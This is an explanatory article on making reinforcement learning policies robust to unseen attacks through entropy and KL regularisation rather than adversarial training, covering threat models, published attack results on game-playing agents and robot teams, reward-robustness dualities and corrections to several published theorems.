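# Reinforcement learning policies that withstand unseen attacks without adversarial training

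## What does it mean to withstand attacks that training never showed?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. Today the policy is usually a neural network. Policies play video games, steer simulated cars and control robots, but many fail badly when someone tampers with their observations or their environment. The common remedy is adversarial training, which trains the policy against an attacker or against worst-case disturbances computed during training. A smaller line of research trains policies only in routine conditions, meaning the ordinary environment with no attacker and no deliberately added disturbance. Its methods add a regulariser, a term in the training objective that rewards or penalises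 some property of the policy, such as how random its actions are. Researchers hope the trained policy will then withstand attacks it never encountered in training.

### Ten robots that have to meet

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and dynamics, which are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after an action. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a team of ten small wheeled robots starts at random places in an arena two metres square and must learn to gather. The state is the position of every robot, the actions are their movements, and one can think of the reward as growing when the robots get closer together.

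The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The routine return is the expected return without an attacker, and the attacked return is the expected return with one.

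Each robot has only its own sensor readings and can't observe the whole state, so the process is partially observable. To compensate, the robot chooses actions based on its history h, the record of what it has observed and done so far. Its policy is then π(a | h), the probability of action a given history h. If someone takes over one robot, its odd movements enter the histories of the other nine and can influence their actions.

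### What the attacker may change

A threat model defines what an attacker may change and by how much. In the robot task, the attacker might alter a robot's observations, so that its sensors place a teammate slightly off its true position, though the actual state is unchanged. Usually each number in the observation may change by at most a small amount ε. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, counts observation attacks among the most extensively studied. The attacker might also corrupt a robot's actions, so that the policy picks "left" but the motors do something else. In a team, the attacker can take full control of a teammate by replacing its policy with a hostile one. The attacker might also change the dynamics, for instance by making the floor slippery or a robot heavier. The uncertainty set is the set of altered dynamics or rewards the attacker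 may choose from.

These threats overlap. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, point out that a perturbed action amounts to altered dynamics, because the same choice by the policy now has a different result. To the nine loyal robots, a hijacked tenth likewise looks like a change in how the world responds. An altered observation, by contrast, does harm only if it changes the action the policy picks. Protection against one threat therefore need not protect against another. For example, a robot that ignores its teammates entirely can't be misled by a hijacked one, but it can still misread its own position.

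Schott and colleagues leave the reward out of their account of robustness in use, because the reward function is needed only during training. It stays on the list here because some of the guarantees claimed for regularisers concern a fixed policy that is scored with a different reward function, chosen to make its score as low as possible.

Write J(π, ν) for the expected return of policy π when attacker ν is at work, and B for the set of attackers that the threat model admits. Robust training looks for the policy that solves

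max over π of [ min over ν in B of J(π, ν) ].

The attacker chooses an attack knowing the policy, so the best policy under attack may differ from the best one in routine conditions. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, illustrate this with two bridges over a valley, a short narrow one and a longer wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one may be better in fog. If, to use invented numbers, the narrow route returns 10 in routine conditions and 2 under the worst attack, while the wide route returns 8 and 6, ordinary training favours the narrow bridge and the max-min objective favours the wide one. Reading the sensors more steadily would help on either bridge, but part of the protection comes from taking a different route, and a regulariser that only makes the network less sensitive to small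 changes in its input may never find that route.

For the robot team, Li and colleagues use an objective that adds the routine return to the worst-case attacked return averaged over the sets of robots an attacker might control. With the bridge numbers and a single threat, the narrow route scores 12 and the wide one scores 14. This objective rightly gives a low score to a policy that gains robustness by giving up the task.

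### Attacking a policy that can no longer learn

For a neural network in a rich environment, nobody can compute the inner minimum exactly, so experimenters approximate it by training the policy, freezing its parameters, and then training an attacker against it.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) explain why this works in *Adversarial Policies*. Once the victim's policy is fixed, its behaviour is part of the attacker's environment. The two-player game becomes an ordinary single-player Markov decision process, where each transition includes sampling an action from the victim's policy, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker. The attacker only needs to play against the victim and doesn't need access to its weights. Assuming a fixed victim is realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it before deployment.

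Li and colleagues follow the same protocol for teams of robots. They train each method from five random seeds, take over each robot in turn, train an attacker for it, and average the results. With ten robots, this makes fifty attacks per method. They describe the attacker as the optimal worst case. That is how it is defined, but a neural network trained for a limited time may fall short of the optimum. Any return reported under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case return, and a high one can come from either a strong policy or a weak attacker.

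### The early attacks

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that reinforcement learning policies share a weakness already known in image classifiers. They trained policies for four Atari games with three algorithms, then perturbed the images on which the policies acted. Their method shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that most discourages the policy's preferred action. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 in many cases cut the score by half or more. Storing the image in the usual 8-bit format would erase a change that small. Policies trained as deep Q-networks, which estimate the return of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate, were the most vulnerable. Perturbations computed against one policy often damaged another trained for the same game, so the attacker did not need access to the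 victim's network.

An attacker in the physical world can rarely edit a camera image pixel by pixel. Gleave and colleagues asked what it could do just by moving its own body. In one of their simulated games, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal opponent stopped the runner in 47% of games. The trained attacker stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, which disrupted the runner's play. The attacker had trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner. When the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the attack worked almost entirely through what the runner observed rather than through physical obstruction.

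That experiment also included two control opponents, one that moved at random and one that did nothing. Both behaved unlike the runner's training partners, yet each won less than 1% of the time. Unfamiliar behaviour alone did little damage in that game, although the same two controls won up to half the games in a penalty shootout. The attack that beat the runner came from a search for behaviour that would beat this particular runner. Coping with unseen random noise or an unseen broken teammate is therefore an easier test for a policy than surviving an attacker trained against it.

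Robot teams have the same weakness. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker in simulation and loaded it into one of ten real robots on the gathering task. The compromised robot lured a teammate away from the majority to join it, which none of the competing attacks managed. The victims' parameters stayed fixed throughout. Poisoning, which corrupts the training itself, calls for other defences.

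Ordinary policies are still vulnerable to attack, though how vulnerable depends on the task. In *RoAd-RL*, a benchmark from June 2026, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön attacked undefended policies at strengths from 0 to 0.05. On a simulated moon landing, a policy trained with soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, kept 59% of its normal score over that range against an iterated gradient attack. A deep Q-network kept 79% against the one-step version. On a highway driving task, the same attacks lowered undefended policies' scores by about 3% at most. Results like the highway ones deserve some suspicion when cited to support a new defence, because an undefended policy would have done nearly as well.

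### Why not simply train against attackers?

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence, according to the survey by Schott and colleagues, and it addresses the max-min objective directly. One objection is the amount of training it requires. The established scheme alternates between improving the policy and improving the attacker, which according to Nakanishi and colleagues takes twice as much interaction with the environment. The increase can be larger still, because the attacker's learning problem may be harder than the policy's own, especially when observations are images, as Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) observe in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*.

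The strength of the attack is also hard to set. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe a narrow bridge that the policy has to cross. If the attacker can scramble everything at that point, the policy cannot get across however long it trains, and it loses the reward signal it might have learned from. If the attacker is too weak, the policy learns nothing from training against it. In their grid world with a fairly large uncertainty set, the policy computed for the worst case avoided the path to the goal altogether. Teams can fail in a similar way. Li and colleagues, in the mutual information paper, say that treating every teammate as a potential enemy can make robots stop cooperating altogether.

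The alternative is to prepare for each possible takeover separately, but the number of cases becomes a problem. Each robot either follows its own policy or is controlled by the attacker, so a team of N robots has 2^N possible partitions into loyal and hostile members. The preprint version, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), excludes the partition with no attacker, which leaves 2^N − 1, or 1,023 for ten robots. With so many cases, training may explore each one too little to produce either a strong attacker or a strong defence.

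That count includes the partition in which the attacker holds all ten robots and nobody is left to defend. If the attacker can hold only one robot, there are 10 cases, and if it can hold one or two, there are 55. The exponential growth is a good argument against enumerating every conceivable takeover, but a much weaker one against training for a small, known number of compromised robots.

Finally, a policy may learn to resist only the attackers it trained with. Gleave and colleagues trained their victim policies further against the attacker that had beaten them. This protected the victims from that attacker, but a newly trained one beat them again, this time by physically getting in their way. The result supports searching for protection that is not tied to one opponent, but it does not show that a regulariser provides it.

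### Where the subject ends

Several related methods also do without a trained attacker, but their training goes beyond routine conditions. Domain randomisation, for example, deliberately varies friction, mass or sensor noise at random during training so that the policy learns behaviour that works across the whole range. The designer has to decide in advance what to vary.

The method of Liang and colleagues is a closer case, though its title can be confusing. It trains no attacker and needs no extra interaction with the environment. For each state, it works out which actions an observation error of up to ε could cause the policy to take, then estimates future return assuming the policy takes the worst of them. The policy is never attacked during training, but the loss includes an attack whose type and size are specified in advance. Some smoothness penalties work in a similar way. These methods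 are useful comparisons, but they do not test whether routine training alone can make a policy robust. Filters added after training to clean up observations are also outside the subject, because they do not change the policy.

The remaining methods train with no compromised robots, no tampered sensor readings and unchanged dynamics, and add a regulariser or constraint defined without reference to any attack. Schott and colleagues consider one family of these methods, those that encourage random actions, suited to smooth variations in the environment but usually not to specific attacks or abrupt changes in dynamics.

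### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Most of these regularisers use one of three quantities from information theory. The examples below measure them in bits, using logarithms to base 2. Many papers use natural logarithms, which only rescales the numbers.

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), measures how random a choice is. A robot that picks each of four directions with probability 0.25 has an entropy of 2 bits. If it picks one direction with probability 0.7 and the other three with probability 0.1 each, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits, and if it always goes the same way, the entropy is zero. Policy entropy is the entropy of the policy's choice of action in each state. State entropy applies the same formula to the share of time the policy spends in each state, and it is high when the policy divides its time evenly among states.

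The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)], measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q. It is zero when the two are equal. If p is the 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 policy and q is the uniform one, the divergence is about 0.64 bits. Swapping them gives about 0.62 bits, so the order matters. An action prior is a reference distribution q that training keeps the policy close to.

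Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For history and action, Li and colleagues write it as I(h; a) = H(a) − H(a | h), the overall entropy of the robot's actions minus the entropy that remains once the history is known. It also equals the average KL divergence between π(a | h) and the overall action distribution p(a). If a teammate goes left or right with equal probability and the robot always follows, the robot's actions have 1 bit of entropy overall and none once the teammate's move is known, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the robot follows only three times in four and otherwise goes the opposite way, the mutual information drops to about 0.19 bits. It is zero for a robot that flips a coin, even though that robot has the highest policy entropy possible with two actions, and also zero for a robot that always drives left, which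 has no policy entropy.

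## Why can a penalty in training stand in for an adversary?

Of the three quantities just introduced, the KL divergence has the most direct mathematical link to robustness. Suppose training maximises a policy's expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from an action prior. This penalised reward equals the lowest expected reward the policy could receive if an adversary changed the reward function within certain limits. Training with the penalty therefore solves a max-min problem without an adversary.

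### From the penalty to the adversary

Start with a single decision. The policy picks action a with probability π(a) and receives the reward r(a). Let π0 be the action prior and α the strength of the penalty. The regularised objective is

E_π[r] − α·D(π‖π0).

Logarithms in this section are natural, because exponentials appear alongside them.

Now let an adversary replace r with another reward function r′. Write c(a) = r(a) − r′(a) for the cut it makes to the reward of action a, so that a negative cut is a raise. The adversary may choose any cuts that satisfy

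α·log Σ π0(a)·exp(c(a)/α) ≤ 0.

The average of exp(c(a)/α) under the prior can be at most 1. An action whose reward stays the same contributes exactly 1 to that average, a cut contributes more, and a raise contributes less, so the adversary has to offset every cut with a raise somewhere else. Because the exponential grows so quickly, a large cut needs disproportionately more offsetting than a small one.

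The policy's expected loss to this adversary is Σ π(a)·c(a). Dividing the loss by α and subtracting the divergence gives

Σ π(a)·c(a)/α − D(π‖π0) = Σ π(a)·log[ π0(a)·exp(c(a)/α) / π(a) ].

The logarithm is concave, so an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The right-hand side is therefore at most log Σ π0(a)·exp(c(a)/α), which the constraint keeps at or below zero. The loss can't exceed α·D(π‖π0), and so

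E_π[r′] ≥ E_π[r] − α·D(π‖π0) for every r′ in the uncertainty set.

The adversary can push the policy all the way down to this bound. Jensen's inequality becomes an equality when the expression in square brackets is the same for every action, which happens when c(a) = α·log[π(a)/π0(a)]. These cuts use up the adversary's allowance exactly, because Σ π0(a)·π(a)/π0(a) = Σ π(a) = 1. The worst-case reward is

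r′(a) = r(a) − α·log[π(a)/π0(a)].

It is lower than the original reward for actions that the policy picks more often than the prior does, and higher for actions that it picks less often. Since all this holds for any policy, the policy that maximises the regularised objective is also the one with the best worst case:

max over π of [ E_π[r] − α·D(π‖π0) ] = max over π of [ min over r′ of E_π[r′] ].

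In a task with many steps, the same inequality holds in each state. Summing it over states, weighted by how often the policy visits them, extends the guarantee to the whole return. This assumes that the visit frequencies stay the same, which is true when only the reward changes.

With a uniform prior, the divergence penalty becomes an entropy bonus. If the prior picks each of n actions with probability 1/n, the divergence is D(π‖π0) = log n − H(π). For the robot with four directions, the divergence and the entropy always add up to 2 bits. The regularised objective becomes E_π[r] + α·H(π) − α·log n. The last term is the same for every policy, so as long as all runs have the same length, rewarding entropy and penalising divergence from a uniform prior lead to the same trained policy.

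### Two arms

A two-armed bandit is a task with one state and two actions, called arms. Let arm 1 give a reward of 2 and arm 2 a reward of 1, with α = 1 and a uniform prior π0. The regularised objective is highest when each action's probability is proportional to π0(a)·exp(r(a)/α). This makes arm 1 e times as likely as arm 2, with probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The table compares this policy with two others.

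| Policy | Routine return | Penalty | Guaranteed return | Worst-case rewards (arm 1, arm 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 | just above 1.31, extremely high |
| Regularised (0.73, 0.27) | 1.73 | 0.11 | 1.62 | 1.62, 1.62 |
| Fair coin | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 2.00, 1.00 |

Ordinary training would always choose arm 1, because that gives the highest routine return, but this policy has the worst guarantee of the three. The adversary can raise arm 2's reward without limit and without helping a policy that never pulls that arm, and each raise allows a larger cut to arm 1. The cut can approach log 2, about 0.69, but never reach it. The fair coin matches the prior, so no permitted change to the rewards can hurt it, but its routine return is low. Compared with always choosing arm 1, the regularised policy has a routine return 0.27 lower and a guarantee 0.31 higher.

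Against the regularised policy, the adversary makes both arms worth the same. To see why, suppose the adversary had to choose first and the policy could respond. If one arm had a higher reward, the policy would pull that one, so the adversary does best by making them equal, and the lowest equal value it can achieve is 1.62. The outcome is therefore 1.62 whichever side moves first. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

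The arms are equally good for the policy only as long as the adversary keeps those particular rewards. If the policy switched to always pulling arm 1, it would still earn 1.62 at first, but the adversary could then change the rewards and lower that towards 1.31. With the 0.73 to 0.27 split, the adversary can't gain by such a change.

### What a stronger penalty does

The uncertainty set grows with α. In the bandit, the largest possible cut to arm 1 is α·log 2, which is 0.07 for α = 0.1, 0.69 for α = 1 and 6.93 for α = 10. When α = 0.1, the adversary can barely lower either reward, and the regularised policy pulls arm 1 almost every time, compared with only 52% of the time when α = 10.

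A stronger penalty protects against a larger set of reward functions, but the return it guarantees for each of them falls, from 1.93 to 1.62 to 1.51. In the limit of very large α, the constraint requires only that the unweighted average of the two rewards be at least 1.5. The policy then chooses the two actions with equal probability, so its expected reward is that average, and the guarantee holds by definition rather than because of training.

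### How the idea developed

The adversary first appeared in work on a different subject, decision-makers who can't examine every option. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) studied an agent that starts from a prior policy and improves it until its resources run out, with the KL divergence measuring the resources used. They showed that this agent behaves as if it were playing against an imaginary adversary. The adversary can subtract any amount from each option's reward, but it incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. In the bandit above, its best choice is to subtract 0.38 from the reward for arm 1 and add 0.62 to the reward for arm 2, which again makes both worth 1.62. Without a KL penalty in the agent's objective, the adversary has no power. Ortega and Lee proved this for single decisions, on the grounds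 that choosing a policy for a long task can count as one decision made at the start.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, applied the idea to entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning. They described a game in which one player picks the policy and the other picks the reward function, and compared it to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who randomises is harder to beat than one who always plays rock.

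Eysenbach and Levine's later paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), states the result as a theorem about an explicit uncertainty set. The theorem assumes finite rewards and a policy that gives every action some probability. The adversary may choose any reward function r′ for which log Σ exp(r(a) − r′(a)), added up over the steps of a run and averaged over the policy's runs, is at most a constant ε. Theorem 4.1 equates the worst case over this set with the expected return plus the policy's entropy, for some positive ε. This is slightly off, because by the same argument as above, the worst case is return plus entropy minus ε, and the two are equal only when ε is zero. The error doesn't affect training, because a fixed ε lowers every policy's score by the same amount.

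Without the prior π0(a) in the constraint, the worst-case reward is r(a) − log π(a). Oddly, this is never lower than the original reward, since a probability is never more than 1. In the bandit, the adversary's worst attack on the regularised policy would raise the reward of both arms to 2.31. Eysenbach and Levine were also surprised to find that a larger α shrinks the uncertainty set.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, resolved both puzzles by restoring the prior. The entropy bonus and the KL penalty train the same policy, but the entropy objective is higher by α·log n, and each uncertainty set contains the reward functions under which the policy earns at least the value of its objective. As α grows, this minimum return rises in the entropy version, so its set shrinks, and falls in the KL version, so its set expands. The two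 versions therefore differ in how much return they guarantee, but the trained policy is equally robust under both. The KL version is more useful because the entropy version protects against rewards that only increase, which few people need.

Brekelmans and colleagues also worked out the worst-case rewards for tasks with many steps. At the optimum, the adversary cuts each action's reward by the action's advantage, which is how much better it is to take that action now than to follow the policy as usual. In their grid world, the agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square just left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. The researchers confirmed that these changes leave the agent indifferent between its actions in every state. With a weak penalty, the agent behaved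 almost deterministically and the adversary could change very little.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved the most general version. Their theorem covers any objective that is a concave function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. This includes the KL penalty, but also imitation of an expert and bonuses for spreading visits evenly over states. For each such objective there is a price that an adversary pays for changing the reward, and the highest value any policy can reach equals

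min over r′ of [ best return achievable under r′ + price of r′ ].

They add that a regularised policy is optimal for the worst-case reward, which they call "particularly striking". This can mean little, since every policy in the bandit is optimal when both arms give a reward of 1.62. A step in their proof shows that all policies also earn the same return in longer tasks whenever the worst-case reward has the form they derive for soft actor-critic, the entropy-based algorithm mentioned in the previous section. The regularised policy differs from the others in its guarantee against the whole uncertainty set.

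A designer can also start from the adversary instead of the penalty. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, let the designer choose a set of possible reward changes and then derive the matching penalty, which is the largest expected loss that any change in the set can cause. This order is safer for a designer with a definite threat in mind, because picking the penalty first means accepting whatever uncertainty set comes with it.

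### Two experiments with altered rewards

Eysenbach and Levine tested their theorem on four simulated control tasks. They compared soft actor-critic with a standard algorithm that has no entropy bonus and with a method that trains on adversarially chosen rewards. Soft actor-critic and the standard algorithm both earned high ordinary returns, but only soft actor-critic did well under the worst-case reward. That reward is r − log π, whose expected value is the ordinary return plus the policy's entropy. Soft actor-critic had trained on this same quantity, apart from the weight on the entropy term. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm optimises its own objective well, which is a weaker finding than robustness to an independent attack.

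In a more independent test, Husain and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on a pendulum-balancing task with a faulty reward, which was about 5 too high wherever the true reward was −5 or lower. They then scored the policies on the true reward. A moderate entropy bonus did better than none, but a strength of 1 hurt performance. The pattern was similar on a simulated running task, where performance worsened at a strength of 2.5.

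The improvement is real, but the duality does not explain it. The true reward is lower than the faulty training reward in some places and never higher. The constraint excludes every such change, because it requires any decrease in reward to be offset by an increase elsewhere. Husain and colleagues mention that regularisers can also make the training objective smoother and training more stable, and either effect might explain the improvement.

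### What this adversary cannot do

The adversary in the duality can change only the reward. Protection against such changes is useful for a policy that is still learning, or for one trained on a reward that someone had to guess. Brekelmans and colleagues mention rewards learned from human preferences as a natural application. For a frozen policy, though, a changed reward affects only the score.

The derivation compares r and r′ under the same action probabilities and the same state visits, but the attacks in the previous section change one or the other. If an attacker alters an observation, the policy chooses from the wrong action probabilities. If the attacker alters the dynamics or hijacks a teammate, the policy ends up in different states. Derman and colleagues conclude that penalties on the policy alone cover only uncertain rewards, and that altered dynamics need a further penalty that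 depends on the policy's expected future return. Eysenbach and Levine extend their theorem to altered dynamics, but it then requires training on a different reward.

Even among changes to the reward, the set leaves out the most obvious ones. For example, it excludes the case where arm 1's reward drops from 2 to 1.9 and arm 2's stays at 1. To cut arm 1's reward by 0.5, the adversary has to raise arm 2's by at least 1.05. The guarantee covers shifts in reward from the policy's favourite actions to the ones it neglects, but not changes that only lower rewards.

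The uncertainty set may also depend on the policy. Eysenbach and Levine average their constraint over the states that the policy visits, so an adversary can make a large cut to the reward in one state and offset it in another. Two policies that visit different states therefore have different uncertainty sets, and their guarantees cover different threats. For the KL penalty, imposing the constraint separately in every state, as in the derivation above, avoids this. However, the set that Derman and colleagues associate with the same penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities. In the bandit, it consists of all reward functions that give at least 1.62 on each arm. This set is smaller than that of Brekelmans and colleagues but has the same worst case, so one penalty can correspond to more than one uncertainty set.

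Which policy earns more depends on the adversary. Suppose the bandit has a small fault and pulls the wrong arm one time in ten. Choosing arm 1 now pays 1.9 on average and choosing arm 2 pays 1.1, which puts the new rewards just outside the uncertainty set. The regularised policy earns 1.68, still above its guarantee of 1.62, but a policy that always chooses arm 1 earns 1.90 despite its weaker guarantee. Always choosing arm 1 stays ahead until the machine pulls the wrong arm half the time.

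## Do more random actions protect a policy when its environment is altered?

A new obstacle, a displaced part or a heavier limb changes the effects of a policy's actions. Eysenbach and Levine extended the reward duality to such changes in dynamics, but the resulting guarantee is very weak. In their experiments, though, policies trained to act more randomly often succeeded after changes that made ordinary policies fail. On tasks that need precise actions, the same training can make a policy perform very badly even without an attack.

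### What the entropy bonus rewards

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning trains a policy with an entropy bonus at every step. The weight α of this bonus is called the temperature.

The entropy bonus also counts the entropy that the policy will collect later, so training with it differs from adding noise to a finished policy. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there. The soft value of the state is α·log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α). This exceeds the value of the best action by α·log 4 when four actions are equally good, but by almost nothing when one is good and the other three are terrible. Training therefore favours states that leave the policy many acceptable actions.

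Acting more randomly may protect a policy by varying the routes it takes. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by four equally good routes and someone blocks one of them. A policy that picks a route at random succeeds three times in four, while a policy that takes the same route every time always or never succeeds, depending on which route is blocked. If the blocked route is chosen at random, both policies have the same average success. The random policy does better when the block falls on the fixed policy's route, which is where an attacker who knew that policy would put it.

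The other benefit is that the policy learns to keep farther from danger, which helps even if it stops acting randomly once deployed. This matters because many papers train a random policy but evaluate its deterministic version, as Eysenbach and Levine noted in 2019. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studied a grid world with a cliff along one edge. Beside the cliff, only three of the four moves are safe, so a safe policy's entropy there is at most log 3, compared with log 4 elsewhere. At higher temperatures, which reward entropy more, the most likely path stayed farther from the cliff.

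Massiani and colleagues then trained policies on a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopper, with a penalty for falling but no added disturbance. They tested the policies for 100 episodes per temperature, adding random noise to each policy's most likely action. Policies trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger noise but performed somewhat worse. The hopper moved more slowly, and after some training runs it stood still. The penalty for falling has to grow with the temperature, since a large enough entropy bonus eventually outweighs any fixed penalty.

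### A bound for altered dynamics

Theorem 4.2 of Eysenbach and Levine covers runs of T steps with positive rewards and α = 1. To protect the return under a reward r, the designer trains on a different, "pessimistic" reward:

r̄(s, a) = (1/T)·log r(s, a) + H[s′ | s, a].

The second term is the entropy of the next state s′. If the dynamics are equally random everywhere, this term is constant and the designer can ignore it.

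The attacker replaces the dynamics p with p′. In a state s, this change has a cost of

log Σ p(s′ | s, a) / p′(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all actions and next states and becomes an integral if they are continuous. The cost is large when p′ makes a previously likely transition rare. The uncertainty set contains every p′ whose cost, added up over a run and averaged over the policy's runs in the original environment, is at most ε.

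The proof turns the altered dynamics into an altered reward. The return under p′ equals an average over runs in the original environment, with each run weighted by how much likelier p′ makes it. Taking the logarithm and applying Jensen's inequality twice shows that the log of the altered return is at least

log T + E[ Σ (1/T)·log r ] − E[ Σ log(p/p′) ].

The last term works like a cut to the reward. By the same kind of argument as in the reward duality, it can be at most ε minus the combined entropy of the actions and next states. This gives

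worst-case return ≥ exp( J̄ + log T − ε ),

where J̄ is the policy's return plus entropy in the original environment, scored with r̄.

The published theorem leaves out the ε term, which makes its bound false. The same omission in the reward theorem did not matter for training. Consider a one-step task with deterministic dynamics and four actions that each give a reward of 1, so every policy has a return of exactly 1. For a policy that picks each action with equal probability, the published bound is exp(log 4) = 4, which is too high even after adding the entropy bonus to the return, for a total of 2.39. Restoring ε corrects the bound. The unaltered dynamics already have a value of log 4 on the measure that ε limits, so ε must be at least log 4 and the guaranteed return is at most 1. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) keeps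 the ε term in its own bounds.

Eysenbach and Levine's Lemma 4.3 puts ε, which sets the size of the uncertainty set, at no less than the policy's total entropy over a run. They conclude that the theorem isn't empty and that a higher temperature enlarges the set. But this minimum is too small to admit any altered dynamics. Since no probability p′ exceeds 1, the ratios p/p′ for each action add up to at least 1. With n actions, any dynamics therefore require an ε of at least log n per step, while the policy entropy is at most log n. The two can be equal only if the dynamics are deterministic and the attacker doesn't change them. The lemma's exact formula for ε has a second term that could make the set larger, but that term depends on the attacker's dynamics.

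In the corrected bound, the designer can choose any ε, so more policy entropy raises the return that the bound guarantees for a given set but doesn't enlarge the set.

### How large a shift does it cover?

Eysenbach and Levine work through an example in which the state s and the action a are numbers between −10 and 10. The next state follows a normal distribution with mean A·s + B·a and variance 1. The attacker shifts the mean by β and raises the variance to 2.

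For each action, the ratio p/p′ integrates over next states to √(8π)·exp(β²/2). Integrating over actions multiplies this by 20, the width of the action range. The cost per step is therefore

½β² + ½·log(8π) + log 20 ≈ ½β² + 4.61.

The paper has log(8√π) instead of ½·log(8π), which raises the constant to about 5.65. The difference comes from two errors in the derivation. It uses a factor of 2 where the ratio of the two normal distributions gives √2, and its last line introduces another factor of 2.

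At a variance of 2, a shift of 1 needs a budget of 5.11 per step, and a shift of 2 needs 6.61. The entropy of a policy on this action range is at most log 20, about 3.00, so the minimum in the lemma doesn't cover any shift, not even β = 0. No other variance brings the required budget below 4.61. If the attacker leaves the variance at 1, the required budget is infinite, as Eysenbach and Levine point out, so their calculation excludes even the original environment. This happens because the next state can range over the whole number line. If it were kept between −10 and 10, the original environment would need a budget of about log 400, or 5.99.

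A designer can choose a budget of 6.61 per step to cover a shift of 2 with a variance of 2, but the guaranteed return then becomes tiny. Even a completely random policy contributes only 3.00 of entropy per step, and the dynamics add 1.42. The shortfall of 2.19 divides the guaranteed return by about 9 at every step, or by more than three billion over ten steps.

### A guarantee for a different reward

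The reward covered by the theorem's guarantee also differs from the one used in training, as Eysenbach and Levine stress. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the reward r lies between 1 and 10. The pessimistic reward then varies by only 0.023 per step, while the entropy bonus for four actions can be as high as 1.39. A policy trained on the pessimistic reward at α = 1 would therefore act almost at random.

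Conversely, if someone trains on an ordinary reward r in an environment that is equally random everywhere, the theorem gives a guarantee for the reward exp(T·r). Few designers would want that guarantee, because over 100 steps a difference of 0.1 in r changes the guaranteed reward by a factor of about 22,000.

Eysenbach and Levine also say that the guarantee may not extend to the uncertainty sets other researchers use, such as all dynamics within a given KL divergence of the original. The theorem therefore can't explain why, in their experiments, a policy trained on a task's usual reward still succeeds when a new obstacle is added.

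### New obstacles, moved pucks and displaced holes

In the first experiment, Eysenbach and Levine trained two policies to push a puck to a goal on an empty table with a simulated robot arm. Both used the same soft actor-critic code and differed only in temperature, which was 0.01 for the high-entropy policy and 0.00001 for the other, so the comparison isolates the entropy bonus well. After training, three small blocks, each 3 cm wide, were placed roughly across the middle of the direct route. Over 100 episodes, the high-entropy policy often pushed the puck around the blocks, while the other almost always hit them. Variety should help most in this case, because the blocks stood where a policy that usually takes one route was most likely to go.

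How much random actions help depends on how varied the routes are. When Ashlag and colleagues put a wall between the puck and the goal, a bonus for both state entropy and policy entropy gave substantially better results than one for policy entropy alone.

Eysenbach and Levine next left the table clear and moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. All the policies did well when the puck wasn't moved, but only the one trained with the highest temperature could handle the larger displacements. The result shows that more entropy in training can make a policy more tolerant of disturbances, although these were random pushes rather than attacks.

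The high-entropy policy also did better at pressing a button whose position had changed. Eysenbach and Levine made this change by shifting the button's position in the policy's observations, so the test is closer to an observation attack. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) likewise reports a link between entropy bonuses and resistance to observation noise.

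The peg insertion task, in which a robot had up to 200 steps to put a peg into a hole, comes closest to a real attack. For each trained policy, Eysenbach and Levine used an evolutionary search to find the displacement of the hole that did the most harm. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm only the high-entropy policy still solved the task, and beyond that neither did. This is better evidence than a test with random displacements because the search targeted each policy separately. The attack was still limited because it could only set the hole's position and couldn't respond to the robot's movements.

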